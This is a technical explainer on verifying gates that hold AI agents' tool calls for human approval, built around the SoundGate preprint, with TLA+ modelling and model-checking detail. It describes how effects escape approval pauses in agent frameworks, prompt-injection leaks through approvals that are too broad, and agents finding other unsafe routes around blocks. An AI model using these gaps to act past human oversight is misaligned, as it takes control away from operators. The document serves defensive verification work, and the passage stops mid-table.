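# Verifying the safety of AI agent action gates: model checking, proof and conformance testing

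## What an action gate is and what verifying one involves

An action gate is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect, and admits it, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. Such actions include capturing a payment, sending an e-mail and deploying code, and many are irreversible. Verifying a gate means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that it never lets through an action its rules forbid, whatever the agent proposes and in whatever order the requests arrive.

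Computer security has used programs of this kind for decades under the name reference monitor. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) presents SoundGate, a reference monitor built for language-model agents. An unusually wide range of evidence supports it: proofs about a simplified description of the gate, an exhaustive search of that description, and tests that compare it with the running program. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London. He made the measurements alone, and the software has changed since then.

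### From a tool call to an effect

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives a weather lookup and a refund as example tools and describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the language model a prompt and the list of tools. The language model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs its own code for that tool, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. One reply may contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does.

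Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour. The language model emits a request, and the developer's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) carries it out. The program that runs this loop is called a harness, or an agent framework when it comes as a ready-made library. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the language model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision".

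A gate belongs between the request for a tool and the running of that tool. In the simplest arrangement, the developer wraps each tool in code that calls the gate first and runs the tool only if the gate returns "release". Khan's wrapper is 22 lines of Python.

The gate controls the *effect*, the externally visible result of an action. Khan places the effect at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke it on its own. For example, the mail server has accepted the message, or the request that captures the payment has been sent. Drafting the e-mail and asking the gate for permission are not effects. The definition is strict enough that every trial has a yes-or-no answer to whether the effect came before the person's decision.

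Other gates from 2026 have the same structure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) splits the process into propose, decide and execute, and confines the language model to proposing. *ActGov* (2026) checks each proposed call against a policy set verified in advance, and *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into rules that a gate evaluates on every call. These three mainly address whether an agent may take an action at all, while SoundGate addresses timing and repetition. It holds effects that await a human decision and refuses those that a person has rejected, that have already happened, or that belong to a cancelled run.

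### An approval pause that stops only one branch

Agent frameworks already come with approval steps. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, has a function that stops an agent and waits for a person. LangChain's manual page for it, *Interrupts*, says it can "pause graph execution at specific points" and suggests it for database changes and financial transactions. Khan found that the pause covers only the branch of work that asked for it. Other branches can still take consequential actions before the person answers, which readers of the manual page would not expect.

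LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of small functions, in rounds, and every function that is ready runs in the same round. When a function requests approval, it pauses, but the others in that round finish before control returns to the program that can ask a person. If one of them issues a refund, the refund goes through before the person sees the request, and clicking Reject can't stop it. Khan calls this a sibling leak. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects that shared a round with the pause happened during it. The 363 effects downstream of the approval all waited, as did 331 parallel effects due in later rounds.

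The leak appeared in five of the six frameworks that Khan examined: LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript port, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI 1.15.1, requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no earlier pause that could leak.

Those tests used scripted plans and no language model, so they did not show whether a real model would ever make the parallel requests that trigger the leak. In a live experiment, Khan gave four language models three tasks chosen to provoke such requests, running each task 100 times per model. Whenever a reply included the consequential call alongside another call, a LangGraph 1.2.7 workflow ran with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential effect on the other. Without the external gate, the effect happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with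 Llama-3.3-70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek-chat. With every effect routed through SoundGate, it happened in 0 of 1,200. The language models and framework versions date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The overall rate of 18 percent is specific to those four language models and three tasks. The framework, however, accounts for the effect escaping all 215 times that a model bundled its calls. Khan did not find this surprising, given how the scheduler works. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on LlamaIndex (121 leaks in 300 runs) and on the JavaScript port (143 in 300), again with no leaks through the gate.

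The leak is probably rare in ordinary use, though its frequency depends heavily on the task. Khan also recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup, but 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more consequential calls. On five tasks that each required two independent effects, such as deploying code and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan searched public bug trackers and found no user reports of an effect escaping during a pause.

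Another fair objection is that the set-up put the pause on one branch and the effect on another. The 363 effects downstream of an approval did wait. A developer who puts a pause inside every consequential tool, a pattern LangChain also documents, should therefore avoid this particular leak if they don't miss any. SoundGate has the same weakness, since it cannot check calls to a tool that nobody has wrapped.

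Khan's argument for a gate is more general than the experiment. If branches run in parallel and a pause stops only its own branch, a system must either make every branch with effects wait its turn, let some effects escape the pause, or have a component outside the schedule check the decision before releasing each effect. That component could be inside the framework. Khan puts it outside so that one gate can serve several frameworks and keep working when they are upgraded, but this is an engineering preference that does not follow from the argument.

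### States, steps, safety and liveness

A gate that refused everything would also have scored 0 of 1,200, because every held effect in that experiment was rejected. Khan ran a separate trial to test whether the gate lets approved calls through. In twenty τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, all twenty consequential calls went through. Verification has standard names for these two requirements, blocking what is rejected and allowing what is approved, and they are easiest to see on a very small model.

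A *model* here is a precise, simplified description of the gate as a set of states and the steps permitted between them, not a language model. For example, a gate that handles a single e-mail has two states, *held* and *sent*, and starts in *held*. The only permitted step that changes its state is *approve*, which leads from *held* to *sent*. The gate can also stay in its current state at any moment.

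"The e-mail never goes out without an approval" is a *safety property*, a statement that something bad never happens. It is true of this model because no other step leads to *sent*. Adding a *timeout* step from *held* to *sent* would make it false. Taking that step once would violate the property, and nothing that happened later could repair the violation. Every violation of a safety property likewise occurs at a specific moment that can be identified.

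"The held e-mail eventually goes out" is a *liveness property*, which says that something good eventually happens. It fails in the model because the approver may never answer. But no finite recording can prove the failure, since the approval might still come after the recording stops. Khan verifies only safety properties for SoundGate and leaves liveness to the approver and the framework, arguing that a gate cannot make a person answer.

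The omission matters in practice. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), Deng, Lu and colleagues tested approvals and rejections in pairs, on the same business data, and scored separately whether rejected work stopped and whether approved work got done. CrewAI 1.15.37 suppressed all 672 rejected effects, so a check for safety alone would have passed it, but it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones because it did not reschedule the approved step after certain pauses. Some public workflows for n8n, an automation tool, had the opposite fault, with 4 of 59 comparable workflows performing the protected action after a person had chosen Reject. Deng and colleagues could measure completion because they limited the number of turns. A deadline technically makes completion a safety property, which a test can refute by showing that the approved work was not done in time.

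### Why the proof can leave the language model out

Nobody knows how to prove comparable properties of the agent itself. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Such guarantees are difficult because a language model generates the agent's plans stochastically and the requirements usually exist only in ordinary prose. On one benchmark, between 24.8 and 34.2 percent of machine translations from prose into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

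A proof about a gate assumes nothing about the language model. It treats the agent as an unknown source of requests, which may come in any order, repeat or arrive after a cancellation, and shows that the gate's rules hold regardless. The proof therefore covers requests the agent makes because an attacker planted a plan in a customer's message, and it still holds if a newer language model replaces GPT-4o.

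The remaining part is a small piece of ordinary software. SoundGate's core keeps four collections of records (released, rejected, held and cancelled). Its verdict depends only on those records and the current request, so the same records and request always give the same verdict. A search or a proof can cover a program like this completely.

Some designs use a second language model as the checker. *NOMOS* compares this design with its own gate on airline tasks and finds no significant difference in task success, but the checker required 347 language model calls at run time, while the gate required none. When the checker was a locally run language model, it scored 16 points lower than the gate.

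*VReAct* (2026) notes that determinism makes a gate's decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct, since the gate passes any action that is wrong in a way its rule does not express. In *ActGov*, a language model still extracts the facts used in the deterministic check, so the guarantee depends on the extraction being accurate. A gate also judges each action separately. Dantas and colleagues cite one study in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

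### Three questions

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* includes a short theorem about its gate. If the checker is deterministic, correctly implemented and on every path to execution, then no output of the language model can cause an action that the checker denies. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the conditions, so the work is in establishing that they hold. This involves three questions, each with its own methods. The methods include *model checking*, an automatic search through every reachable state of a finite model, and *mechanised proof*, in which a program checks each step.

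| Question | Methods | SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the properties? | Model checking, mechanised proof | Both |
| Does the deployed code match the model? | Refinement proof, or tests that compare the two | Tests and bounded checks, no refinement proof |
| Does every action pass through the gate? | Wrapping every tool, operating-system confinement | An assumption, which confinement can enforce for the channels it covers |

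The relation between code and model is called *refinement*. The real program behind the two-state example would have network connections, a log file and a lock, none of which the model includes, so the comparison considers only whether the e-mail is held or sent. The code refines the model if every run of the code, compared on that basis, is a run the model permits. If a forgotten retry path sent a held e-mail without approval, the code would not refine the model, and the theorem would still be true of the model but not of the code.

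A refinement proof shows that the code does not depart from the model in any run. Tests in which the two agreed show this only for the runs tested, though they make a departure less likely in other runs. Khan respects this distinction and claims only "refinement evidence" for SoundGate.

Whether every action passes through the gate (*complete mediation*, in the language of reference monitors) depends on how the developer has connected the rest of the system, so work on the gate's code alone cannot settle it. For instance, Anthropic's web search, web fetch and code execution tools run on Anthropic's servers. They have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the reply, which is too late for a gate inside that application to block them.

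## Stating the safety properties and writing the model

An operator who clicks Reject expects the action not to happen. To check a gate against that expectation, someone must first write it as statements that every run of the system either satisfies or violates. Khan writes one clause for each stop control that agent frameworks offer. For approval, no effect that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision. For rejection, a rejected effect never happens. For resuming after a pause, each effect happens at most once. For cancellation and timeouts, no further effect happens once the caller has seen the run stop.

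These clauses are about events in the outside world, but a gate controls only its own verdicts. Khan therefore restates them as four properties of the gate's "release" verdict:

1. Hold until decided: the gate never releases an effect that needs approval before it has recorded a decision.
2. Reject cancels: the gate never releases a rejected effect, however often the agent resubmits it.
3. Release once: the gate releases each effect at most once, including when the agent retries it.
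4. Fence on cancel: once someone cancels a run, the gate refuses every later submission from it and drops the effects it was holding.

All four are safety properties, and they protect the outside world only if every tool waits for its release before acting.

### The gate's records and the order of its checks

Each submission to SoundGate contains a run, a key and a flag for whether the effect needs approval. The run is one execution of the agent. The key is a name for the effect, such as `refund:17` for a refund on order 17, and it stays the same on a retry. The run and key together form the effect's *identity*.

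Besides the four collections of records already mentioned, the gate keeps a fifth for closed runs. *Released*, *rejected* and *pending* contain identities, where pending means held and awaiting a decision. *Cancelled* and *closed* contain runs. Closing a run saves memory, since released and rejected records would otherwise accumulate indefinitely. When a run has finished, the gate deletes its records and keeps only the fact that it is closed.

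On a *submit* request, the gate makes these checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the run is cancelled or closed, refuse.
2. If the identity is in released, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If the identity is in rejected, refuse it as rejected.
4. If the identity is already pending, keep holding it.
5. If the flag asks for approval, add the identity to pending and hold it.
6. Otherwise, add the identity to released and release it.

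Khan added the fourth check after randomised tests exposed a bug. Resubmitting a held effect with the approval flag off made the gate release it but keep the old pending entry, so a later approval released the effect again.

A *decide* request contains an identity and a yes-or-no answer. The gate refuses it if the run is cancelled or closed, or if the identity is not pending, for example because an earlier decision released or rejected it. Otherwise the gate removes the pending entry and records the identity as released or rejected. A *cancel* request adds the run to cancelled and drops its pending entries. A *close* request adds the run to closed and deletes everything recorded about its identities.

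Here is what happens to a refund in run A that a person rejects:

| Request | Verdict | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Submit `refund:17`, approval needed | Held | Pending: (A, `refund:17`) |
| Submit it again, as a retry | Held | No change |
| Decide: no | Refused | Rejected: (A, `refund:17`) |
| Cancel run A | None needed | Rejected: (A, `refund:17`); cancelled: A |
| Submit it again, from a leftover worker thread | Refused, run cancelled | No change |

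Either the cancellation record or the rejection record would have stopped the last request. The gate reports the cancellation because it checks that first. Reordering the first three checks would change only the reason reported for a refusal, but all three must come before the release in step 6.

If the operator had closed run A instead of cancelling it, the gate would have deleted the rejection, and only the check for closed runs would have stopped the late retry. Without that check, the gate would have treated the retry as a new request and released it if it had arrived with the approval flag off.

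### Why the key alone cannot identify an effect

Suppose the gate identified each action only by its key, and runs A and B, for two different customers, both used the key `issue_refund`. Releasing A's refund would make B's look like a duplicate, and rejecting A's would block B's. Worse, B's held refund could replace A's in the pending records. An approver who had read A's request and clicked Approve would then release B's refund. Khan keeps counterexamples of this kind as permanent tests.

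Payment services often avoid such collisions by requiring globally unique keys. Khan prefers the pair because developers then only need to keep keys unique within one run.

The developer still has to choose keys well. One option is to name the effect in the code that calls the tool, as Khan does in all his integrations. Another is to compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's arguments, which are the same when the framework re-runs the step. A third is to reuse the framework's identifier for the call, but some frameworks may create a new one on each attempt.

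In that case a retry has a new identity, and the gate can release both attempts. Khan calls this a safe failure because no identity is released twice. That seems too generous, since the customer may still receive two refunds. Property 3 still holds, but it no longer prevents a retry from repeating the effect. The opposite mistake, giving two different effects the same key, is easier to notice because the gate refuses the second effect as a duplicate.

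### The model in TLA+

TLA+ is a language, designed by Leslie Lamport, for describing a system as variables and the steps that may change them. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, so `pending'` is the new value of `pending`. The symbols `/\` and `\/` mean "and" and "or", `\E` means "there exists", `\A` means "for all", and `#` means "is not equal to". `\cup` and `\cap` are set union and intersection. The following sketch uses Khan's rules but is not his own file:

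```
---- MODULE Gate ----
CONSTANTS Runs, Keys
VARIABLES released, rejected, pending, cancelled, closed
vars == <<released, rejected, pending, cancelled, closed>>

Stopped(r) == r \in cancelled \cup closed

Init == /\ released = {}  /\ rejected = {}  /\ pending = {}
        /\ cancelled = {} /\ closed = {}

Submit(r, k, needsApproval) ==
  /\ ~Stopped(r)
  /\ <<r, k>> \notin released \cup rejected \cup pending
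  /\ IF needsApproval
       THEN pending' = pending \cup {<<r, k>>} /\ UNCHANGED released
       ELSE released' = released \cup {<<r, k>>} /\ UNCHANGED pending
  /\ UNCHANGED <<rejected, cancelled, closed>>

Decide(r, k, approved) ==
  /\ ~Stopped(r)
  /\ <<r, k>> \in pending
  /\ pending' = pending \ {<<r, k>>}
  /\ IF approved
       THEN released' = released \cup {<<r, k>>} /\ UNCHANGED rejected
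       ELSE rejected' = rejected \cup {<<r, k>>} /\ UNCHANGED released
  /\ UNCHANGED <<cancelled, closed>>

Cancel(r) ==
  /\ cancelled' = cancelled \cup {r}
  /\ pending' = {e \in pending : e[1] # r}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<released, rejected, closed>>

Close(r) ==
  /\ closed' = closed \cup {r}
  /\ released' = {e \in released : e[1] # r}
  /\ rejected' = {e \in rejected : e[1] # r}
  /\ pending' = {e \in pending : e[1] # r}
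  /\ UNCHANGED cancelled

Next == \E r \in Runs :
          \/ Cancel(r)
          \/ Close(r)
          \/ \E k \in Keys, b \in BOOLEAN :
               Submit(r, k, b) \/ Decide(r, k, b)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

Inv == /\ released \cap rejected = {}
       /\ pending \cap (released \cup rejected) = {}
       /\ \A e \in released \cup rejected \cup pending : e[1] \notin closed
====
```

`Init` describes the empty gate, and `Next` lists every step that can change its records. Under `Spec`, the gate starts in `Init` and then, at each moment, either takes a step from `Next` or stays as it is. A refused request changes no records, so the sketch needs no separate step for it.

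With two runs and two keys, the sketch has 729 reachable states, the same number Khan reports for his model. In an open run, each key is unused, pending, released or rejected, which gives 16 combinations for two keys. In a cancelled run, no key can be pending, which leaves 9. A closed run keeps only the record of whether it was also cancelled, which adds 2. That makes 27 states for one run and 27 × 27 = 729 for two.

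The invariant, `Inv`, has three parts. No identity is both released and rejected. A pending identity is neither released nor rejected. A closed run has no pending, released or rejected identities left. Khan chose these conditions so that every step preserves them, which later allows a proof for any number of runs.

The four properties follow from the invariant and the steps. Property 2, for example, is that a rejected effect is never released. Only `Submit` and `Decide` can add an identity to `released`. `Submit` excludes rejected identities, and `Decide` acts only on pending ones, which by the invariant are not rejected. Closing the run deletes the rejection, but the effect still cannot be released, because `Submit` excludes closed runs and the invariant guarantees that a closed run has nothing pending for `Decide` to release.

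### A caller that may submit anything

The proof does not need a model of the agent because the `\E` in `Next` allows any run to submit any key, with the approval flag on or off, at any moment and any number of times. A property of `Spec` therefore holds for every agent that can only send requests to the gate. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) models the AI in the same way, as a procedure that may return any action.

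This saves the verifier from having to predict what agents will do, which matters because nobody would plan for some harmful sequences, such as resubmitting a held effect with the approval flag off. A correctly written tool wrapper would never do that, so tests of normal use would probably miss the resulting double release.

The model also leaves decisions unrestricted. Khan points out that an operator can add a timer that rejects any effect held past a deadline, and that this requires no new proof because the model already permits a rejection at any time. If the timer fails, the effect stays held.

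The model accepts approvals from anyone, so the properties would still hold if an agent approved its own refund. SoundGate's server can prevent this by requiring a cryptographic code on each decision, but the model doesn't include that code.

The approval flag is a similar weak point because it arrives with the submission, and property 1 covers only effects whose flag is on. If the wrapper leaves the flag off for a refund, the gate releases the refund at once without violating any property. The developer's code must therefore set the flag, and the agent must not be able to change it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) instead puts this choice in the gate's policy, where no individual call can alter it. By default, a person must approve every irreversible action, and only verification of the skill (a package of instructions the agent has loaded) can remove that requirement. A model of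 that gate could let the caller choose everything except whether to ask for approval.

### Specifications that are true but useless

Deleting `Submit` and `Decide` from `Next` produces a gate that refuses everything. The sets of identities stay empty forever, so the invariant and all four properties hold.

To rule this out, the verifier should also check that a legitimate action can pass. A simple method is to run the model checker on the claim that `released` always stays empty, which should be false. If the gate works, the checker will find a counterexample, a sequence of steps ending in a release. The shortest one in this sketch is a single submission with the approval flag off, which doesn't test approvals. With the flag fixed to on, the shortest counterexample is a submission followed by an approval, which is the path the verifier needs to confirm.

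*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a check of a calendar agent using the modelling tool Alloy. Without policies, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external e-mail. With policies in force, it found no such sequences, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and e-mail the participants.

Real rules fail this check. When the compiler in *NOMOS* translated "authenticate the user before any action", the first version of the rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule blocked 95.9 percent of the calls it covered in runs that had completed their task correctly. A search for one successful path would have missed this, because some calls got through. The developers found the problem by replaying recordings of an agent that had worked without the gate.

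Safety properties do not determine how much a gate may reduce an agent's usefulness. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gave agents read-only permission, which reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent but also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

Even when the gate works, a property can hold trivially. For example, "A rejected effect is never released" is true of a model in which nobody can reject anything. This is called *vacuity*, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces its detection in model checking to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues. The standard test, which *LASA* (2025) sets out for chip designs, replaces part of a formula with "true" and then with "false". If the formula's truth value is the same both times, that part had no effect. For SoundGate, a simpler check is to confirm that the model reaches a state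 in which someone has rejected an effect and the agent can submit it again. *Bounded Loops* notes that hand-written gates in agent harnesses have no comparable check, so such faults recur unnoticed.

A specification can also leave out something important. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. IronFleet is written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. IronFleet's code processed each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the code that recognised repeated requests, the program still passed verification.

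The three-part invariant has the same gap. If `Submit` skipped the check for released identities whenever the approval flag was off, a retry would get a second release. The customer would receive two refunds, but the invariant would stay true because adding an identity to a set that already contains it leaves the set unchanged. Property 3 therefore needs its own statement about releases. One way to write it is to give each identity a counter that every release raises by one and that closing a run does not reset, then require that no counter exceeds one. Khan proves "no identity releases twice" as a separate property in Verus, a verifier for Rust.

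Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it permits several for some input. Weak specifications are common. Among the single-method programs in one benchmark, 70.2 percent of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak. One program was supposed to count the rungs a ladder still needed, but its specification required only a non-negative number. A version that always returned 0 satisfied the specification, although the original program returned 462 for one input.

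SoundGate's four properties are weak in this sense, since a gate that refuses everything also satisfies them. Its rules for submitting and deciding are strong because they fix one verdict for each combination of records and request. It is therefore worth comparing the deployed code with the rules as well as the properties, since the rules can also reveal a gate that refuses too much.

### What the four properties leave out

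Property 1 requires only a decision, so an operator who approves every request without reading it still satisfies the property. Khan explicitly excludes the quality and timeliness of human decisions, including automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. A timer can at least limit the wait for a decision. In a test with a half-second deadline, the gate refused a valid approval that arrived after the timer had rejected the effect.

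The properties also do not cover the details of what the person approved. They refer only to a run and a key, so for the key `refund:17` they would still hold if the amount changed from $20 to $2,000 after the approval. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates the danger with an e-mail agent. An attacker's instructions can make the agent send out a secret if Alice's approval permits the next e-mail with any content, but if it permits only the exact reply she read, the attacker's e-mail goes through only when it is identical to that reply.

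Using a hash of the arguments as the key would tie each SoundGate approval to exact arguments, provided the wrapper hashes the arguments the tool will use. However, each rejection would also apply only to those exact arguments. An agent whose $20 refund was rejected could request $19.99 under a new key, and a person would have to reject that too. With a named key, one rejection blocks both refunds, but one approval covers any amount. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by keeping the named key and storing the approved arguments beside it, but SoundGate's model does not include stored arguments.

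This problem occurs in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for flaws that three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover the effect the agent carried out. In the other 5, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example when someone rewrote a script that had already been approved. A gate could satisfy all four of SoundGate's properties in all 17 cases, provided each had a recorded approval.

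Timing leaves another gap, because someone may cancel the run after the gate releases an effect but before the tool performs it. Property 4 still holds, because it restricts only later submissions, but the effect happens after the cancellation, which breaks the original clause about cancelled runs even though the tool waited for its release. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall a released effect. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service performing the action check the approval and perform the action in one indivisible operation. In a coding experiment, the owner withdrew approval for twelve production releases before the agents published them. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all twelve, and one that also checked the approval at the moment of publishing published none.

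## Model checking the gate with TLA+

At small sizes, the TLA+ sketch of the gate has few enough states that a computer can check the invariant in every one. The usual program for this is TLC, which *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) introduced for checking designs such as multiprocessor memory systems. Part of the motivation was an earlier attempt to prove one such design correct, which had taken two person-years and about 6,000 lines of proof, mostly proofs of invariants. A model checker can show that a proposed invariant is false before anyone spends months trying to prove it.

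TLC reads the specification and a short configuration file. For the gate, this file names the invariant `Inv` and gives the constants specific values, such as two runs (A and B) and two keys.

### How TLC searches

TLC keeps a set of all the states it has reached and a queue of those whose successors it has yet to work out. The search goes as follows:

1. Find every state that satisfies `Init`, check the invariant there, and put the state in the set and the queue.
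2. Take the state at the front of the queue and work out every state that one step of `Next` can lead to.
3. Look up each of these successors in the set. If it is new, check the invariant, add the state to the set and put it at the back of the queue.
4. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty or a state violates the invariant.

With two runs and two keys, the sketch has one start state, the empty gate, which has 12 successors. Eight come from the agent submitting any of the four identities with the approval flag on or off, and four come from someone cancelling or closing either run. Later steps increasingly lead back to states already in the set. For example, releasing A's refund and then B's gives the same state as releasing them in the opposite order. When no step leads to a new state, the queue empties and the search is complete. The result then covers request sequences of any length,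 since a longer sequence can only revisit the same states.

Because TLC takes states from the front of the queue and adds new ones at the back, it examines every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. The first violation it finds is therefore one of the nearest, so the counterexample is as short as possible. Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC uses a single thread, because multiple threads can examine states slightly out of order.

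Storing millions of full states would take a lot of memory, so the set contains only a 64-bit *fingerprint* of each state, with a pointer to the state that led to it. If TLC finds a violation, it follows the pointers back to the start and then repeats the steps forwards, choosing the successor with the right fingerprint each time. Two different states could have the same fingerprint, in which case TLC would treat the second as already visited and would neither check it nor explore from it. TLC reports an estimated probability that this made a search incomplete, as *The TLA+ Toolbox* (2019) explains.

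### SoundGate's three searches

Khan ran TLC on his model at three sizes. All three searches were complete and found no violation in the final version.

| Runs | Keys | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 |

The largest search took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. TLC estimated the probability of a fingerprint collision at 0.0018, about 1 in 550, which is small but not negligible for a check presented as exhaustive. A collision would hide a violation only if TLC had no other way to reach that violation. The search with three runs and three keys has far fewer states that could collide.

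TLC generated 4.2 billion states in the largest search, counting repeats, and this figure can be derived from the gate's interface. Four runs and three keys make 12 identities. The agent can submit each with the flag on or off (24 requests), a person can answer yes or no for each (24), and someone can cancel or close each run (8). That makes 56 possible requests in every state, and multiplying by the 74,805,201 distinct states gives about 4.19 billion. Khan's model therefore seems to include refused requests as steps that leave the state unchanged, and the sketch omits those steps.

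### Why the count grows so fast

For *k* keys and *r* runs, the number of distinct states is

(4^k + 3^k + 2)^r

Khan reports only the totals. The formula is derived here from the gate's rules. It extends the earlier count of 27 × 27 to other sizes and reproduces all three totals. In the brackets, 4^k is the number of possible situations for an open run. A cancelled run has no pending keys, so it has 3^k. A closed run has 2, one with a cancellation and one without.

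Runs share no records, so any situation of one run can occur with any situation of another. The total number of states is therefore the product of the number of situations for each run. With three keys, one run has 64 + 27 + 2 = 93 situations, so three runs have 93³ = 804,357 states and four have 93⁴ = 74,805,201.

| | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 key | 9 | 81 | 729 | 6,561 |
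| 2 keys | 27 | 729 | 19,683 | 531,441 |
| 3 keys | 93 | 8,649 | 804,357 | 74,805,201 |
| 4 keys | 339 | 114,921 | 38,958,219 | 13,206,836,241 |

This growth is known as *state explosion*. A fifth run with three keys would bring the total to about 7 billion states, and TLC would need more than two days at the speed of Khan's largest search. It would probably take longer, because TLC slows down considerably when the fingerprints no longer fit in memory, according to *TLC Model Checker*, a wiki page based on a thesis by Markus Kuppe. The number of states grows similarly in other systems. In *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022), a distributed algorithm had 4,097 states with four nodes and 262,145 with six.

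The formula also shows that the largest search is less impressive than its size suggests. Its 74.8 million states are every combination of the same 93 situations across four runs. Adding the fourth run could expose only a fault that needs four runs at once. Under SoundGate's rules there is no obvious way for such a fault to arise, since each request reads and changes the records of a single run.

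The second run is much more valuable, because a search with one run cannot reveal the collisions that arise when a gate identifies effects by key alone. A second key is also useful, because cancelling or closing a run must affect all of its keys, not just one. Two runs and two keys therefore cover the interactions in SoundGate's rules, and that search has only 729 states.

### Choosing the bounds

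Different rules would need different bounds. If an operator allowed each run at most three held effects, the model would need at least four keys to check that rule. With only three keys, it could reach the limit but never exceed it, so TLC would report no violation even if the gate ignored the limit.

Many verifiers rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, which holds that most design errors already show up in small models. Yu and colleagues give a supporting example. One of their memory specifications took so much computation to explore that TLC could finish only with two processors making at most one request each, and even this model exposed an error. But the hypothesis is a generalisation from experience. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) check models with two or three agents and two capabilities, and note that finding no violation at that size does not guarantee correctness for larger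 models.

Models with queues or counters need an extra bound, because these can grow forever even when the number of agents is fixed. The usual method is a constraint, such as a maximum of three messages per queue. TLC does not explore past a state that breaks the constraint, so it can report success without exploring what happens after a fourth message. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks coordination protocols for agents, writes its queue limits as invariants instead. Exceeding a limit is then a violation, which shows the developer that the bound was too small or the queue too long. SoundGate's model needs no such limit, because its records are sets drawn from a fixed list of runs and keys.

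### A rejection that came too late

TLC found a defect in an earlier version of SoundGate. If someone rejected an effect that the gate had already released, the gate recorded it as both released and rejected.

In the TLA+ sketch this cannot happen, because every decision requires a held effect. Khan's gate seems to be more permissive. He reports that with two runs and two keys, every state is within 6 steps of the empty gate. In the sketch, the farthest state takes 10 steps, because both runs must be cancelled and both effects in each run must be submitted and then rejected. It would take 6 if the gate could record a rejection without a prior submission. The depth of 17 that TLC reported for the largest search fits the same explanation, with 16 steps plus the start state. So Khan's gate apparently lets an operator reject an effect before the agent has submitted it, which is harmless and may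 even be useful. The sketch and Khan's model can therefore have the same 729 states and still permit different steps, so matching state counts are weak evidence that two models agree.

Adding the following step to `Next` gives the sketch this ability, and the defect with it:

```
Reject(r, k) ==
  /\ ~Stopped(r)
  /\ rejected' = rejected \cup {<<r, k>>}
  /\ pending' = pending \ {<<r, k>>}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<released, cancelled, closed>>
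```

The shortest counterexample then has two steps:

| Step | Released | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | Empty |
| Submit `refund:17` in run A, approval off | (A, `refund:17`) | Empty |
| Reject `refund:17` in run A | (A, `refund:17`) | (A, `refund:17`) |

The last state violates the first part of `Inv`, which requires that no identity is both released and rejected. In practice, the gate would more likely reach that state in three steps: the agent submits the refund for approval, one reviewer approves it, and a second reviewer with an outdated screen clicks Reject. TLC would report the two-step version because it is shorter, and the developer would have to work out when something like it could really happen.

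The defect makes SoundGate's log misleading. The log also serves as an audit trail, so an auditor could conclude that a reviewer had stopped a refund that the customer received. The defect does not cause a second refund, because the gate still refuses any resubmission.

Khan changed the gate to refuse any decision about a released effect as a duplicate, whether it is a yes or a no. In the sketch, the equivalent fix is one more condition in `Reject`:

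```
  /\ <<r, k>> \notin released
```

The second reviewer's click now changes nothing, and the answer shows that the effect has already gone through. Khan also added a regression test for this case.

### Which method found which defect

Khan names four defects in different parts of his paper, and his accounts of how he found them do not quite match.

| Defect | What went wrong | How Khan says he found it |
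|---|---|---|
| Double release | Resubmitting a held effect with approval off released it, and a later approval released it again | Randomised tests |
| Late rejection | The gate recorded a released effect as rejected too | TLC; Verus flagged the same step independently |
| Key reuse across runs | One run's held effect replaced another's | The "proof obligations", with no tool named |
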